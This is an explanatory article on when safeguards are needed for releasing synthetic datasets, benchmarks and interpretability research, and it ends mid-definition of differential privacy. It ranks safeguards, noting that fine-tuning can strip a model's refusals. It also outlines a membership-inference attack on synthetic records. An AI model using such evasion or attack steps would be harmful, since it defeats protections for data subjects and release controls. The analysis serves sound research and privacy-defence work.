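# Misuse risk of synthetic datasets, evaluations and research into how AI models work: when safeguards can be relaxed

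## What does it mean to put safeguards on a research release?

Machine learning researchers often publish the dataset, model or code behind a paper so that others can check the work and build on it. People who want to do harm can download the same files. A safeguard is any measure that limits this harmful use. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, 2026), a leading venue in the field, asks every author whether their paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of "data or models that have a high risk for misuse" (question 11 of the checklist in *Formatting Instructions For NeurIPS 2026*). Its examples are pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets, meaning data that a program has copied in bulk from websites.

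### Yes, no and N/A

Authors answer yes, no or N/A, and justify their answer in one or two sentences. In the checklist as a whole, N/A means either that the question does not apply to the paper or that the relevant information is not available. For question 11, NeurIPS defines it more strictly, as meaning that the paper "poses no such risks". An author who answers N/A to question 11 is therefore predicting what strangers could do with the release, whereas N/A on the crowdsourcing question only means that nobody hired crowdworkers. The remaining answer, "no", is for an author who sees a high risk and describes no safeguard, which would be awkward to publish.

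NeurIPS does not generally treat a "no" or N/A on the safeguards question as grounds for rejection. The organisers warn that reviewers will think badly of a "no" on whether a paper's claims match its results, but they give no such warning about safeguards. Reviewers still see the answer, and it appears with the published paper.

Under the other guidelines for question 11, authors who release a high-risk or dual-use model should put controls on its use, for example through usage guidelines, access restrictions or safety filters. Authors who scraped a dataset should describe how they avoided releasing unsafe images. The organisers concede that effective safeguards are hard to provide and that many papers need none, and they ask for a "best faith effort". They don't say how to decide whether a risk is high.

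The NeurIPS checklist question on safeguards is fairly new. NeurIPS began to require statements on broader impact in 2020 and replaced them with a checklist a year later. According to *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), the checklist was meant to get authors to "think about, hopefully address, but at least document" the weaknesses and possible harms of their work without taking much time, and they were expected to mark some questions N/A with hardly any effort. The *NeurIPS 2022 Paper Checklist Guidelines* (NeurIPS, 2022) still had no separate item on safeguards and mentioned restricted release only as one possible remedy under societal impact. By 2024 the checklist included safeguards as question 11, which *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reproduces in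 nearly its present wording. Answering N/A to this question is a substantive claim, even though the checklist was designed to let authors give that answer quickly.

### What the Code of Ethics asks for

The *NeurIPS Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) includes the Code of Ethics that underlies the checklist. Under the code, authors should consider whether people could foreseeably use their technology to injure or kill, whether through direct application, side effects or potential misuse. NeurIPS refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons systems more lethal. Authors should also be open about whether their approach could help with fraud, theft, harassment or the impersonation of public figures.

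Like the checklist, the code calls for controlled use of high-risk models on release, for example through a code of conduct that users must follow to get access. It also calls for a licence that states what the data or model is for and what its limits are, to prevent misuse. Medical, biometric and similarly sensitive data should have stronger protection in storage and distribution. Authors who expose a security hole should follow the system owner's responsible disclosure procedure, which usually means reporting the hole privately and giving the owner time to fix it before publishing.

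The same list also calls for openness. Authors should make code, model weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model) and other details accessible so that outsiders can audit the work, and every submission should include enough information to reproduce its results. The ethics code has no rule for cases where openness and control conflict, so authors have to decide how to balance them. If a reviewer doubts their decision, he or she can flag the paper, and a committee of ethics reviewers then comments on it. The committee cannot reject a paper, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases.

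### Misuse, dual use and marginal risk

Misuse is the deliberate use of a release to cause harm. A burglar who opens a stranger's door with a lock-picking set is misusing it, but a homeowner who jams her own lock with the set has had an accident. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) similarly defines misuse risks as those in which an AI system helps a person cause harm. NeurIPS uses the term more broadly, to include both "intentional or unintentional" misuse. The narrower sense is more useful for thinking about safeguards, because a clear warning label may do a lot to prevent the homeowner's accident but won't stop the burglar.

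Something is dual-use if it can serve both good and bad purposes, as lock picks serve both locksmiths and burglars. Most useful research is dual-use to some degree, so calling a release dual-use does not settle whether it needs safeguards. Selling lock picks only to registered locksmiths is an example of a safeguard.

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. If every hardware shop in town sells picks, one more shop adds very little. In symbols,

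$$\text{marginal risk} = E[\text{harm} \mid \text{release}] - E[\text{harm} \mid \text{no release}],$$

where $E$ stands for the expected amount. If a town could expect 40 burglaries a year without the new shop and 41 with it, the shop's marginal risk is one burglary a year, however alarming the other 40 are. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* takes the same approach to cyberattacks and biological weapons: its risk models separate the baseline harm, without AI, from the additional harm that AI makes possible.

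Kapoor and Bommasani (2024) applied the idea to open foundation models, which are large general-purpose models whose weights anyone can download. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their framework:

1. Specify the threat: who would do what, to whom.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without the release.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without the release.
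4. Give evidence of the risk that the release adds.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Researchers who say that their data add nothing new have usually asserted step 4 and left out the other steps. But "low marginal risk" is an empirical claim that can turn out false. Asserting it without the other steps may be fine for a table of random numbers, but is less so where the baseline is in doubt. Kapoor and Bommasani found that for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, existing research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models.

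A comparison between a model's capabilities and those already available can go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only copies cheap and accessible capabilities, but holds that a comparison on release day does not settle how much harm may follow. One reason is that a later user can weaken the developers' built-in protections through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset.

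### The main safeguards, from weakest to strongest

NeurIPS names most of the usual safeguards but does not rank them. One can rank them roughly by what a determined misuser would have to do to get past each.

| Safeguard | How it works | What gets a misuser past it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The authors state permitted uses and limits beside the files | Ignoring the text |
| Accepted terms | Users agree to usage guidelines or a code of conduct before they download | Agreeing, then breaking the promise |
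| Filtering | The authors remove dangerous items from a dataset, or train a model to refuse dangerous requests | Finding the items elsewhere, or fine-tuning the refusals away |
| Gated access | The authors release only to people who identify themselves and meet stated conditions | Deceiving the gatekeeper, or getting a copy from someone who qualified |
| Hosted access | The authors keep the model on their own servers, answer queries and watch for misuse | Disguising the purpose of the queries |
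| Withholding | The authors keep back part of the release or all of it | Rebuilding it from the paper, or stealing it |

Relaxing a safeguard means moving up this table, towards the licence. The order is only approximate, and filtering in particular could go almost anywhere in it. If researchers delete the only dangerous column from a dataset and nobody else has that column, they have in effect withheld it, but a refusal trained into a downloadable model may be easy to undo.

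The difference between gated and hosted access is sharper. In the top four rows, other people get copies of the files, and the authors can't take those copies back. With hosted access or withholding, the authors can still tighten or loosen access later. Anyone who is unsure about a release can therefore start strict and loosen later, but mostly can't do the reverse.

Measures further down the table are stronger, but they shut out more of the students, auditors and rival teams the release was meant for. For datasets, NeurIPS accepts gated access only in rare cases. Some measures don't fit in the table because they change the timing or contents of a publication rather than who has access to it. One is responsible disclosure. Another is publishing a defence together with the attack, which NeurIPS lists as a possible remedy.

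### Four kinds of synthetic data

Synthetic data are records, text, images or sequences generated by a formula, a simulator or a model rather than collected by observing the world. Authors often argue that their data need no safeguards because they are synthetic. The term covers at least four quite different kinds of data, which can usefully be distinguished by where their information came from.

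Some data come from a known formula. A researcher studying how a network learns a straight line might draw values of $x$ from a bell curve, set $y = 2x + 1$, add a little random noise and release a million pairs. The file is large but holds no more information than the formula, the distributions and the random seed, and anyone who has read the paper can recreate it. Only the formula itself needs checking, since data from a detailed simulator of something dangerous contain the knowledge built into the simulator.

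Other data describe a fictional task, such as an AI assistant sorting the post or finding a missing invoice at an invented company. The staff and emails are invented too, so the data don't expose anyone's private information. But the procedure may still be real. For example, a made-up office network with made-up passwords can give practice in breaking into a real one.

A third source is a general AI model. Researchers might ask a chatbot for ten thousand customer complaints and release the result. The complaints are artificial, but they reflect whatever the model learned from its training data, and the researchers may have no way to know what that was. If someone trains another model on the complaints, the chatbot is called the teacher model and the new model is called the student.

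Finally, some synthetic data comes from a generator fitted to real records. For example, a hospital might train a model on the statistical patterns in its patients' files and use it to produce new rows that look like patients. Each row may describe nobody, but the patterns come from particular people. Outsiders may try membership inference, which means working out whether a given person's record went into a dataset or model.

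The categories overlap. A fictional payroll written by a chatbot belongs to two of them, so whoever releases it needs to consider both the task and the teacher. A release may also consist of the generator itself. The *NeurIPS Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (NeurIPS, 2026) count dataset generators as dataset contributions and require the code when a data generator is a paper's main contribution. Releasing a generator instead of a table makes no difference if the generator is a formula, but one fitted to patient files gives users unlimited rows and possibly the fitted model as well, so there is more to attack.

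### Evaluation and research that aims at understanding

Evaluation work measures what AI systems do. Its most common product is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The NeurIPS category also includes new metrics, testing software, audits and stress tests of existing evaluations, and studies of how people interact with a system.

Evaluation is one kind of understanding-oriented research, whose stated aim is to explain or measure models without making them more capable. Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, is another. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), for instance, is about why language models make up answers instead of declining to give one. Some researchers also build model organisms, which are models given a deliberate flaw so that it can be studied under controlled conditions, much as biologists breed mice with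 a particular disease. Whether the results of any of this research are misused depends on the aims of the people who use them, not on the researchers' aims.

### What falls outside the question

Question 11 concerns the release of data or models. A paper that prints only a method, a proof or a finding releases neither, so its authors can answer N/A without asking what a reader could do with the text. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* answers N/A on the grounds that it releases no pre-trained models, image generators or scraped datasets. The answer is accurate, but it treats the question's three examples as a complete list and ignores the paper's findings. Synthetic data could be overlooked in the same way, because they count as "data" but none of the examples covers them. In April 2026, the checklist guidelines on the NeurIPS website had a narrower version of the question that mentioned only models.

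Question 10, on broader impacts, does cover methods and findings. It requires authors to point out any direct path from their work to a harmful application. Better image generation has a direct path to deepfakes, for example, while a generic algorithm for training networks faster has no such path. The requirement is only to discuss harms, and NeurIPS has relaxed it since 2022. That year, authors who found negative impacts "should" also discuss remedies, but in 2026 they "could". NeurIPS has also removed a reminder from the 2022 guidelines that "being foundational does not imply that research has no societal impacts".

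NeurIPS is strictest about methods in its instructions to reviewers. It gives a paper that ignores the dual-use implications of its method as an example of a clear ethics concern, which it tells reviewers to take straight to the area chair, the senior reviewer in charge of the paper. The paper may then be revised before publication, or rejected with encouragement to submit elsewhere.

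## How do researchers judge the risk of their own work?

Unless a reviewer flags a paper, its authors usually write the only assessment of its risks. In language-processing research, they do this in a checklist, which outsiders mostly could not read until the 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that every accepted paper's checklist would appear alongside it. The organisers hoped that authors would think more carefully about their answers once colleagues could see them.

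ACL Rolling Review took much of its checklist from the NeurIPS 2021 checklist, and it has no separate question on safeguards. The nearest is question A2, which applies to every submission: "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" These risks include malicious use, but also unfairness, loss of privacy and the environmental impact of training a huge model. Authors point to a section of their paper if they answer yes and give a reason if they answer no. They don't have to justify an answer of N/A, whereas NeurIPS requires a justification for that too.

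### The EMNLP 2025 checklists

Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected the completed checklists for all 3,214 papers in two tracks of the conference. The main track had 1,809 papers, and Findings, which generally takes papers with a narrower contribution or a less exhaustive evaluation, had 1,405. Each checklist has 23 questions. In the main track, about 58% of the answers were yes, 11% were no and 31% were N/A.

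A PDF converter alone was only about 75% accurate at extracting the answers in a trial of 30 papers. It misread ticked boxes or lost justifications. The final method took the text of the justifications from the converter and the ticks from an image of each page, then used a language model, GPT 5.4-mini, to combine them into a structured record. Jinnath and Zhao compared the records for 71 papers with the original forms by hand and found three errors in 2,911 items, so the raw counts are probably sound.

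Jinnath and Zhao found that 53% of main-track authors dismiss the potential risks or social impacts of their work. Among authors who answered no to the risk question, 17.1% left the justification empty, the highest rate for any question, compared with 3.1% for the question on the use of AI assistants. Across all questions, Jinnath and Zhao rated 44.9% of the "no" justifications as poor.

They also found that 281 main-track forms (15.5%) contained contradictory answers. Some authors, for example, said they had neither used nor created scientific artefacts such as code or datasets, then said they had documented them. (The abstract gives 6% for contradictions, with no explanation of the difference.) Findings papers had similar problems, with contradictions in 18.1% of forms.

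Jinnath and Zhao conclude that authors treat ethics as an afterthought. The contradictions suggest that many people filled in the form in a hurry, but the 53% and 44.9% figures are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem.

### What the 53% counts

Jinnath and Zhao chart the split between yes, no and N/A for each question, but they don't say in the text which answers make up the 53%. It most likely covers every answer to the risk question other than yes. They examined 223 "no" answers to that question, about 12% of the main-track forms. If those are all the "no" answers, the main track divides roughly as follows.

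| Answer to the risk question | Papers | Share of main track |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 850 | 47% |
| No, with a justification | 185 | 10% |
| No, with an empty justification | 38 | 2% |
| N/A or unanswered | 736 | 41% |

On these figures, most authors said to have dismissed the risks answered that the question did not apply, or skipped it, rather than answering "no". The form did not require them to explain an N/A. The 17.1% who gave no reason for their "no" account for about 38 papers.

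Unanswered questions are a further complication. The published forms have a symbol for authors who did not respond, but Jinnath and Zhao sort all 73,922 answers into yes, no and N/A. That total is exactly 23 answers for each of the 3,214 forms, so they must have coded any blank as one of the three, and they don't say which.

Some later forms of the same kind have blanks. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* for their survey of language technology for social good, Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues (2026) answered the question on limitations but left every question after it blank, including the one on risks. They probably weren't indifferent to risk, since the survey's title mentions an outlook on "Responsible Deployment".

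A "yes" can be equally hard to interpret. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* for a paper on financial risk, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) answered yes and listed over-reliance on company filings, a lack of real-time adaptability and the possible absence of expert input. These are weaknesses of the method, and none involves anyone using it to do harm. Attri and Attri (2026) also answered yes in the checklist for a paper on summarising opinions, but they pointed to a paragraph on potential misuse. Jinnath and Zhao noticed that some researchers who answered yes cited a limitations section that contained only technical details. The share of main-track papers that discuss deliberate misuse is therefore probably below 47%, possibly far below.

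### Counting words

The 44.9% comes from 2,074 "no" answers for which the form required a reason. Jinnath and Zhao called a justification adequate if it had more than ten words and brief if it had one to ten. They counted the 721 brief and 213 empty justifications as failures. Only about a tenth of the answers concerned risk. The rest concerned matters such as licences, experimental settings and annotators' pay, so the 44.9% mainly measures how people fill in forms.

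Word count is also a poor measure of how good a reason is. "All data are random numbers from a seeded generator" tells a reader nearly everything but would fail because it has only nine words, while a long sentence about a commitment to responsible research would pass. In their appendix, Jinnath and Zhao give "The artifacts are used with their original license" as an example of an explanation, but it has eight words and would fail their own test. They acknowledge that counting words is a basic method and suggest that people read the justifications in future work.

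The blank answers are better evidence because, even by a generous standard, an author who leaves a required reason blank has not given one. But only 213 answers were blank, about 10% of those examined.

### Does a missing discussion mean a wrong judgement?

Question A2 is about whether the paper discusses risks, so a "no" doesn't show whether the work has any. An author may answer no because the risks are negligible, because they are serious but there was no room to discuss them, or because they never occurred to the author.

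ACL Rolling Review also gives authors considerable latitude. It expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application, and encourages authors to discuss risks if they see a path to positive or negative applications. Answering something other than "yes" to a checklist question is not grounds for rejection, but a paper can be rejected without review if its authors systematically fail to give either a relevant section or a reason for their answers. An author who proves a theorem about grammars, sees no path to harm and says so has followed the guidance.

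Jinnath and Zhao see the neglect of the risk question as a violation of the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, under which computing professionals should avoid harm. Their data don't support so strong a claim. To show that authors had misjudged the risks, someone would have to read the papers marked N/A, assess their risks independently and compare those assessments with the authors' answers. Jinnath and Zhao did not do this. It would be slow, and the assessors might well disagree with each other.

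Their data support a more modest criticism, that for up to two in five main-track papers, readers cannot find out from the checklist why the authors thought the question did not apply. Readers therefore cannot tell a careful N/A from a careless one. This matters more for releases whose safety depends on details, such as what an artificial dataset contains, than for a theorem about grammars.

### The NeurIPS impact statements of 2020

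NeurIPS had tried a more demanding approach five years earlier, when it required every accepted paper to include a statement on its broader impact, covering both positive and negative outcomes. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it was not applicable.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, extracted the statements from all 1,898 papers. They assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had made an attempt, and read the 361 shorter statements to see which authors had in effect opted out. They counted 185 opt-outs, or 10% of papers. This included 45 of 74 ambiguous statements, such as those where authors said that a statement was not applicable and then mentioned real applications. Counting none of the 74 as opt-outs would lower the rate to about 7%, and counting all of them would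 raise it to about 11%.

The opt-out rate varied much more by subject. About a quarter of papers in theory and optimisation opted out, compared with 2% in applications and 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. NeurIPS had told theorists they could opt out, so their higher rate was to be expected, but it is more surprising that about three-quarters of them still wrote something.

The statements were usually short, with a median of 138 words. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and included a detailed discussion of misuse. Authors also tended to be positive, using synonyms of "positive" an average of 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this count a crude proxy, since an author can describe a medical benefit without using any such word.

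For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read 300 NeurIPS impact statements in random order, grouped what they found into themes, and stopped when further statements added little. Some authors described specific misuses, such as using a text generator for fake news and impersonation. Others mentioned only benefits or declared that their work had no negative impacts. Some repeated the sentence that NeurIPS had offered to authors who saw no foreseeable consequences.

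In 27 of the 300 statements (9%), authors wrote or implied that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In another 30 (10%), authors also described their work as theoretical but mentioned indirect or potential consequences, such as better tools to stop leaks of private information. The two groups may have differed partly because some theory is closer to use than other theory, but authors clearly did not agree on whether theoretical work has consequences to discuss.

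Both teams doubted that most authors had thought for long. They cite Abuhamad and Rheault's survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had spent less than two hours on their statement. Nanayakkara and colleagues add that the statements read as if authors had written them at the end of a project, when it is too late to change much. That may partly be because NeurIPS announced the requirement when many projects were well advanced.

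Authors may take risk more seriously when they have to write prose, but the difference between the 10% who opted out in 2020 and the 53% at EMNLP is weak evidence for this. The two conferences serve different fields. More importantly, a 2020 author who wrote 80 words only about benefits counted as having taken part, but could not honestly have answered yes to a question about risks. The 2020 figures also don't show how often authors answer N/A to the NeurIPS safeguards question, which was introduced later.

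### The reasons for answering N/A

The usual reasons for an N/A fall into a few types. Each addresses a real worry, but often one other than misuse. The published cases below, some from impact statements or other checklists, are illustrations, so they don't show how common each reason is. The invented cases show what a reason would leave unaddressed.

One reason researchers give for judging their work low-risk is that the data are synthetic. If nobody in a dataset exists, the data can't expose anyone, at least where the generator did not learn from real records. But synthetic data can still be misused. Ten thousand artificial phishing emails with invented senders and victims would expose no one, yet they could help a fraudster write better phishing emails. When asked about personally identifying information, Chiu and colleagues explained that their company filings and market data contained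 none. That is a sound answer to a question about privacy, but it would not answer a question about misuse.

A second reason researchers give is that the task is fictional. This addresses direct harm to a particular target, since nobody can rob a real company with an invented company's passwords, but the procedure may still work in the real world. The reason is therefore strong for a task set in a fictional post room and weak for one set in a fictional bank with realistic security.

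Authors may also say that they release nothing high-risk. Sometimes this only restates their answer. Jinnath and Zhao criticise justifications in the EMNLP forms such as "Our work contains no risks", which give a reader nothing to check. A more specific justification is that there are no files to misuse, which does limit what strangers can download. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* answered N/A for this reason.

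But the reason does not apply to the text of the paper. A team that discovers how to get past a chatbot's refusals, explains the method in full and releases no data or model could truthfully answer N/A. The danger of the paper depends on how much work it would take to turn the description into a working attack, and the N/A gives no information about that.

Researchers who build benchmarks or audit models can argue that their work only evaluates. This addresses the concern that the project itself has made a model more capable, since they measured existing models and trained nothing. It does little to address what happens after release, when other people can use the same tasks and scoring rule for their own purposes. It also doesn't account for the test's contents, since a set of questions about making poisons is as much an evaluation as a set about history.

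The claim that the work only explains has a similar gap. It describes what the researchers set out to do, and an explanation of a model's behaviour is often far from any application, but readers may have other aims. The split that Nanayakkara and colleagues found among theoretical papers shows how easily authors can treat the type of research as if it were a finding about its consequences.

Finally, some authors argue that their work adds little new capability. In a 2020 statement quoted by Nanayakkara and colleagues, Biggs and colleagues wrote that their method improved on existing capabilities without introducing "a radical new capability", and was therefore unlikely to facilitate misuse. Unlike the other reasons, this one directly addresses misuse, because it claims that the marginal risk is low. The inference is weak, however, because an improvement that makes a harmful task cheaper or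 more reliable can matter a great deal, even if an expert could already do the task.

Jinnath and Zhao make a similar argument about their own dataset. They note that it would let people identify who wrote each checklist, but that the papers are already public, so the privacy risk is limited. That seems right about privacy. They also chose to report only overall results and not to compare individual authors or institutions. Anyone who downloads the dataset can still make those comparisons, much more easily than by opening 3,214 PDFs. The potential harm is probably small, but it comes from collecting the documents together, not from any single document.

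Several of these reasons can be true of a release without addressing its main risk. For example, a benchmark might measure whether an AI system can break into invented office networks. The data are synthetic, the companies are fictional and the work is only an evaluation, but practice on the invented networks might still help someone break into a real one.

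## Can artificial records expose real people?

An artificial record can expose a real person if information about that person went into it. The main concern is a generator fitted to real records, because some patterns it learns may come from only one or two people.

### Copying, membership and attributes

The simplest kind of leak is copying, because a generator can memorise some of its training records and output them again, exactly or with small changes. For example, if a hospital once treated a 97-year-old retired diver with a glass eye, and a patient with the same description appears in its synthetic file, labelling the file synthetic does not protect his privacy.

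The harm from membership inference depends on the dataset. Learning that someone's record is in a national census reveals little, since nearly everyone's is, but learning that it is among an addiction clinic's patient records reveals that they were treated there.

In attribute inference, an attacker knows a few ordinary facts about someone, such as age, job and household size, and uses the synthetic data to predict something private, such as income or illness. Statisticians call the ordinary facts quasi-identifiers. This can work even on people who were not in the original data. If the synthetic records preserve a strong link between certain habits and a disease, an attacker can use that link to predict the disease in anyone with those habits.

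A more familiar risk is that someone will link a row to a named person. Templ, Thees and Müller (2026) write in *RAPID* that this risk is typically low for fully synthetic data, because no row is a literal record of anyone. Stating that no row describes a real person therefore addresses linking, but not membership or attribute inference.

### An imaginary country with real ancestors

*IMAGIC-500* (Sun, Selby and colleagues, 2025) released records of 500,000 imaginary people for testing methods that fill in missing values. The 19 variables include age, religion, marital status, occupation and household spending. On the NeurIPS checklist, the researchers answered N/A to the safeguards question, on the grounds that the paper "releases a synthetic dataset with benchmarks, so it poses no such risks". They add in the appendix that the data contain no real individuals and therefore pose no risk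 of re-identification.

The sample comes from *Synthetic Data for an Imaginary Country*, a World Bank file that covers about 10 million people in 2.5 million households. REaLTabFormer, a deep learning model, generated the records after training on real survey data. The sources included IPUMS International, which collects census samples from many countries, the Demographic and Health Surveys, and the World Bank's own consumption database. The imaginary country is not meant to resemble any real one.

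Training on real records makes leakage possible but does not show that any occurred. The model may have memorised an unusual household, or it may have learned only broad patterns. Finding out would require an attack on its output by someone who knows which records it was trained on. Sun, Selby and colleagues base their claim of "no risk" on where their rows came from, and they cite no such attack to support it.

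IMAGIC-500's answer of N/A is probably right, but for a reason the paper doesn't give. The World Bank had already published the whole synthetic population under an open licence, so anyone could attack it before IMAGIC-500 existed. Releasing a 5% sample of that public file adds almost no risk, whatever the model memorised. The question of leakage applies to the World Bank's original release.

### Distance to the closest record

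The usual quick check for leakage is to measure how close the synthetic records come to the real ones. For a synthetic record $s$ and the set $R$ of real records that trained the generator, the distance to closest record is

$$\text{DCR}(s) = \min_{r \in R} d(s, r),$$

where $d$ is a measure of how much two records differ. It typically adds up the differences in the numerical columns and a penalty for each mismatch in the others. A DCR of zero means that the generator has reproduced a training record, as *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) explains, and a higher DCR ideally means less risk.

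A raw distance is hard to interpret because real people can resemble each other too. Practitioners set aside some real records that the generator never sees, called the holdout, and measure how close those come to the training records. If the synthetic records are no closer than the holdout records, the dataset passes. Since near-copies are the main concern, practitioners usually compare the closest 5% or so of each group.

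In this invented example, a synthetic dataset passes a privacy test but still exposes a real person. A hospital trains a generator on four patients' records and releases four synthetic records. The distance between two records is the difference in age, plus 10 if the diagnoses differ.

| Group | Age | Diagnosis | Distance to closest training record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 31 | Asthma | |
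| Training | 45 | Diabetes | |
| Training | 58 | Asthma | |
| Training | 97 | HIV | |
| Holdout | 33 | Asthma | 2 |
| Holdout | 47 | Diabetes | 2 |
| Holdout | 60 | Asthma | 2 |
| Synthetic | 36 | Asthma | 5 |
| Synthetic | 51 | Diabetes | 6 |
| Synthetic | 64 | Asthma | 6 |
| Synthetic | 90 | HIV | 7 |

Every synthetic record is further from the training data than any holdout record, so the dataset easily passes the distance test. But a neighbour who knows that the hospital had only one very old patient could infer that she has HIV, because the one very old synthetic patient has it and the generator could have learned that combination only from her. The ​record that reveals her diagnosis is also the one furthest from the training data. The hospital would notice this in a dataset of four rows, but probably not in one with forty columns and a hundred thousand rows.

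*Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that DCR can also overstate the risk when real records naturally cluster. If a thousand patients are almost identical, a synthetic patient will be close to all of them, even though removing any one of them would have changed nothing. The paper also objects that DCR averages over the records, whereas privacy protection has to hold for the person who is worst off. The average can be good even if the only very old patient in the data has no protection.

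### Testing the distance measure against attacks

In *The DCR Delusion* (2025), Yao, Krčo and colleagues checked whether datasets that pass distance tests also resist membership inference. They paired each of three older types of generator with each of three datasets (American census records, British census records and a Portuguese bank's marketing data), and picked 100 unusual people as targets for each of the nine combinations.

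The attack on one target works as follows:

1. The attacker gathers other records from the same population and draws 1,000 training sets from them, adding the target to exactly half.
2. He trains a generator on each set and has it produce a synthetic dataset.
3. In each synthetic dataset, he counts how many rows match the target on various random subsets of columns.
4. He trains a classifier to tell from these counts whether the target was in the training set.
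5. He applies the classifier to the dataset that someone has actually released.

Because of step 3, the attack can succeed where a distance measure fails. A person's influence may show up as slightly too many rows that share her age and postcode, or her job and religion, even if no single row is close to her full record.

Yao and colleagues ran each attack against another 1,000 generators, half of which had been trained on the target. They scored each attack by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it ranks a dataset from a generator trained on the target above a dataset from one that wasn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

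In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic dataset passed both the DCR test and a stricter test that combined DCR with two similar measures. In the other two, at most 12% of datasets failed the stricter test. Yet in most combinations the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a significant fraction of the targets, and for some it exceeded 0.8. It worked equally well on datasets that passed and those that failed.

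Unusual people are easier to find, so Yao and colleagues also attacked every training record for one generator and the American census data. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 20% of the records. That is far from certainty about any of them, but the problem was not limited to a few hand-picked outliers.

They found the same pattern with two diffusion models, a newer type of generator that turns random noise into records step by step. These datasets also passed the DCR test, but the attacks could identify more than 10% of the training records without wrongly flagging anyone outside the training set. The average DCR did not predict which datasets were vulnerable. Its correlation with attack success ranged from −0.03 to 0.47 across four comparisons. If distance protected people, the correlation should have been clearly negative. The 0.47 is positive, although with about ten datasets in each comparison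 it could easily be chance.

The risk depends on the attacker, who needs the target's full record, a large sample of similar people, a good idea of which generator the publisher used, and enough computing power to train a thousand copies of it. In 2024, *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* cited earlier work to argue that membership attacks on synthetic data either relied on unrealistic settings or were too weak to tell generators apart. Yao and colleagues largely answer the complaint about weakness, but not the one about realism. Their results show that the files contain information about individuals, so passing the DCR test doesn't prove that a dataset is private, but they don't show that anyone is likely to make the effort to extract that information.

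Such an attacker would have an even harder time with IMAGIC-500, because he would have to guess which of many surveys in many countries went into the model. If he succeeded, he would learn only that someone had once answered a household survey.

### Predicting a private fact

Templ and colleagues designed RAPID (Risk of Attribute Prediction–Induced Disclosure) to measure how well someone could predict a sensitive attribute, which membership attacks don't measure. The attacker trains a prediction model on the released synthetic data alone, then applies it to real people whose quasi-identifiers the attacker knows. The data owner, who has the true answers, simulates this attack before release and counts how often it would succeed.

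For a number such as income, the attacker succeeds if the prediction is within a chosen margin of the true value. For a category such as marital status, RAPID compares the attacker's confidence in the right answer with how common that answer is. If 90% of people in a town are healthy, an attacker who is 90% confident that a healthy neighbour is healthy has learned nothing from the release. The final score is the share of people for whom the attacker's advantage exceeds a threshold the data owner sets.

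As a demonstration, Templ and colleagues generated synthetic data from a file based on the European Union's survey of income and living conditions. They trained random forests, a standard prediction method, on the synthetic records. The forests predicted the marital status of people in the original file with 82% accuracy, and many of the income predictions were also close.

No real person's marital status was exposed in this example, because the "real" people were themselves a realistic synthetic population. The 82% is also hard to interpret without a baseline, which Templ and colleagues don't give. If 60% of the people were married, an attacker could score 60% by guessing "married" every time, and could do better by guessing "single" for 20-year-olds and "widowed" for some 80-year-old women. Templ and colleagues use the example to make a similar point, that raw accuracy is a poor measure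 of disclosure.

A more basic disagreement is whether such predictions are leaks at all. The statistician Tore Dalenius, whom Templ and colleagues quote, held in 1977 that a release discloses information whenever it lets someone determine a sensitive value more accurately than before. By that standard, a study showing that smokers get lung cancer discloses something about every smoker. Templ and colleagues accept that eliminating such inferences would require destroying every meaningful relationship between sensitive and ordinary variables, which would make the data useless. They still want data owners to measure the risk, because a correct guess about people's health or income can harm them whether or not their own records contributed to it.

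Both positions seem reasonable, but they call for different safeguards. If the danger comes from one person's record, the publisher can limit that record's influence on the generator. If it comes from a true pattern in the population, removing any one person doesn't help, and the publisher has to make the pattern less precise, restrict who gets the data or accept the risk. IMAGIC-500 is unusually safe in this respect because it pools patterns from many countries into an imaginary one, which makes them a poor guide to any real person.

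Unexpected columns can also reveal a sensitive attribute. *Generating Multi-Table Time Series EHR from Latent Space with Minimal Preprocessing* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator of synthetic patient histories built from three tables (laboratory tests, prescriptions and infusions) in each of two hospital databases, with nearly all their columns kept. For one of the databases, a classifier could identify a synthetic patient's sex perfectly from the laboratory results, because the tables list the normal range beside each result, and for some tests that range differs between men and women.

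### Differential privacy

Distance tests and simulated attacks share a weakness, which is that a cleverer attacker may come along later. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that holds against any attacker. It limits how much the presence of one person's record can change the output. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ in a single record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

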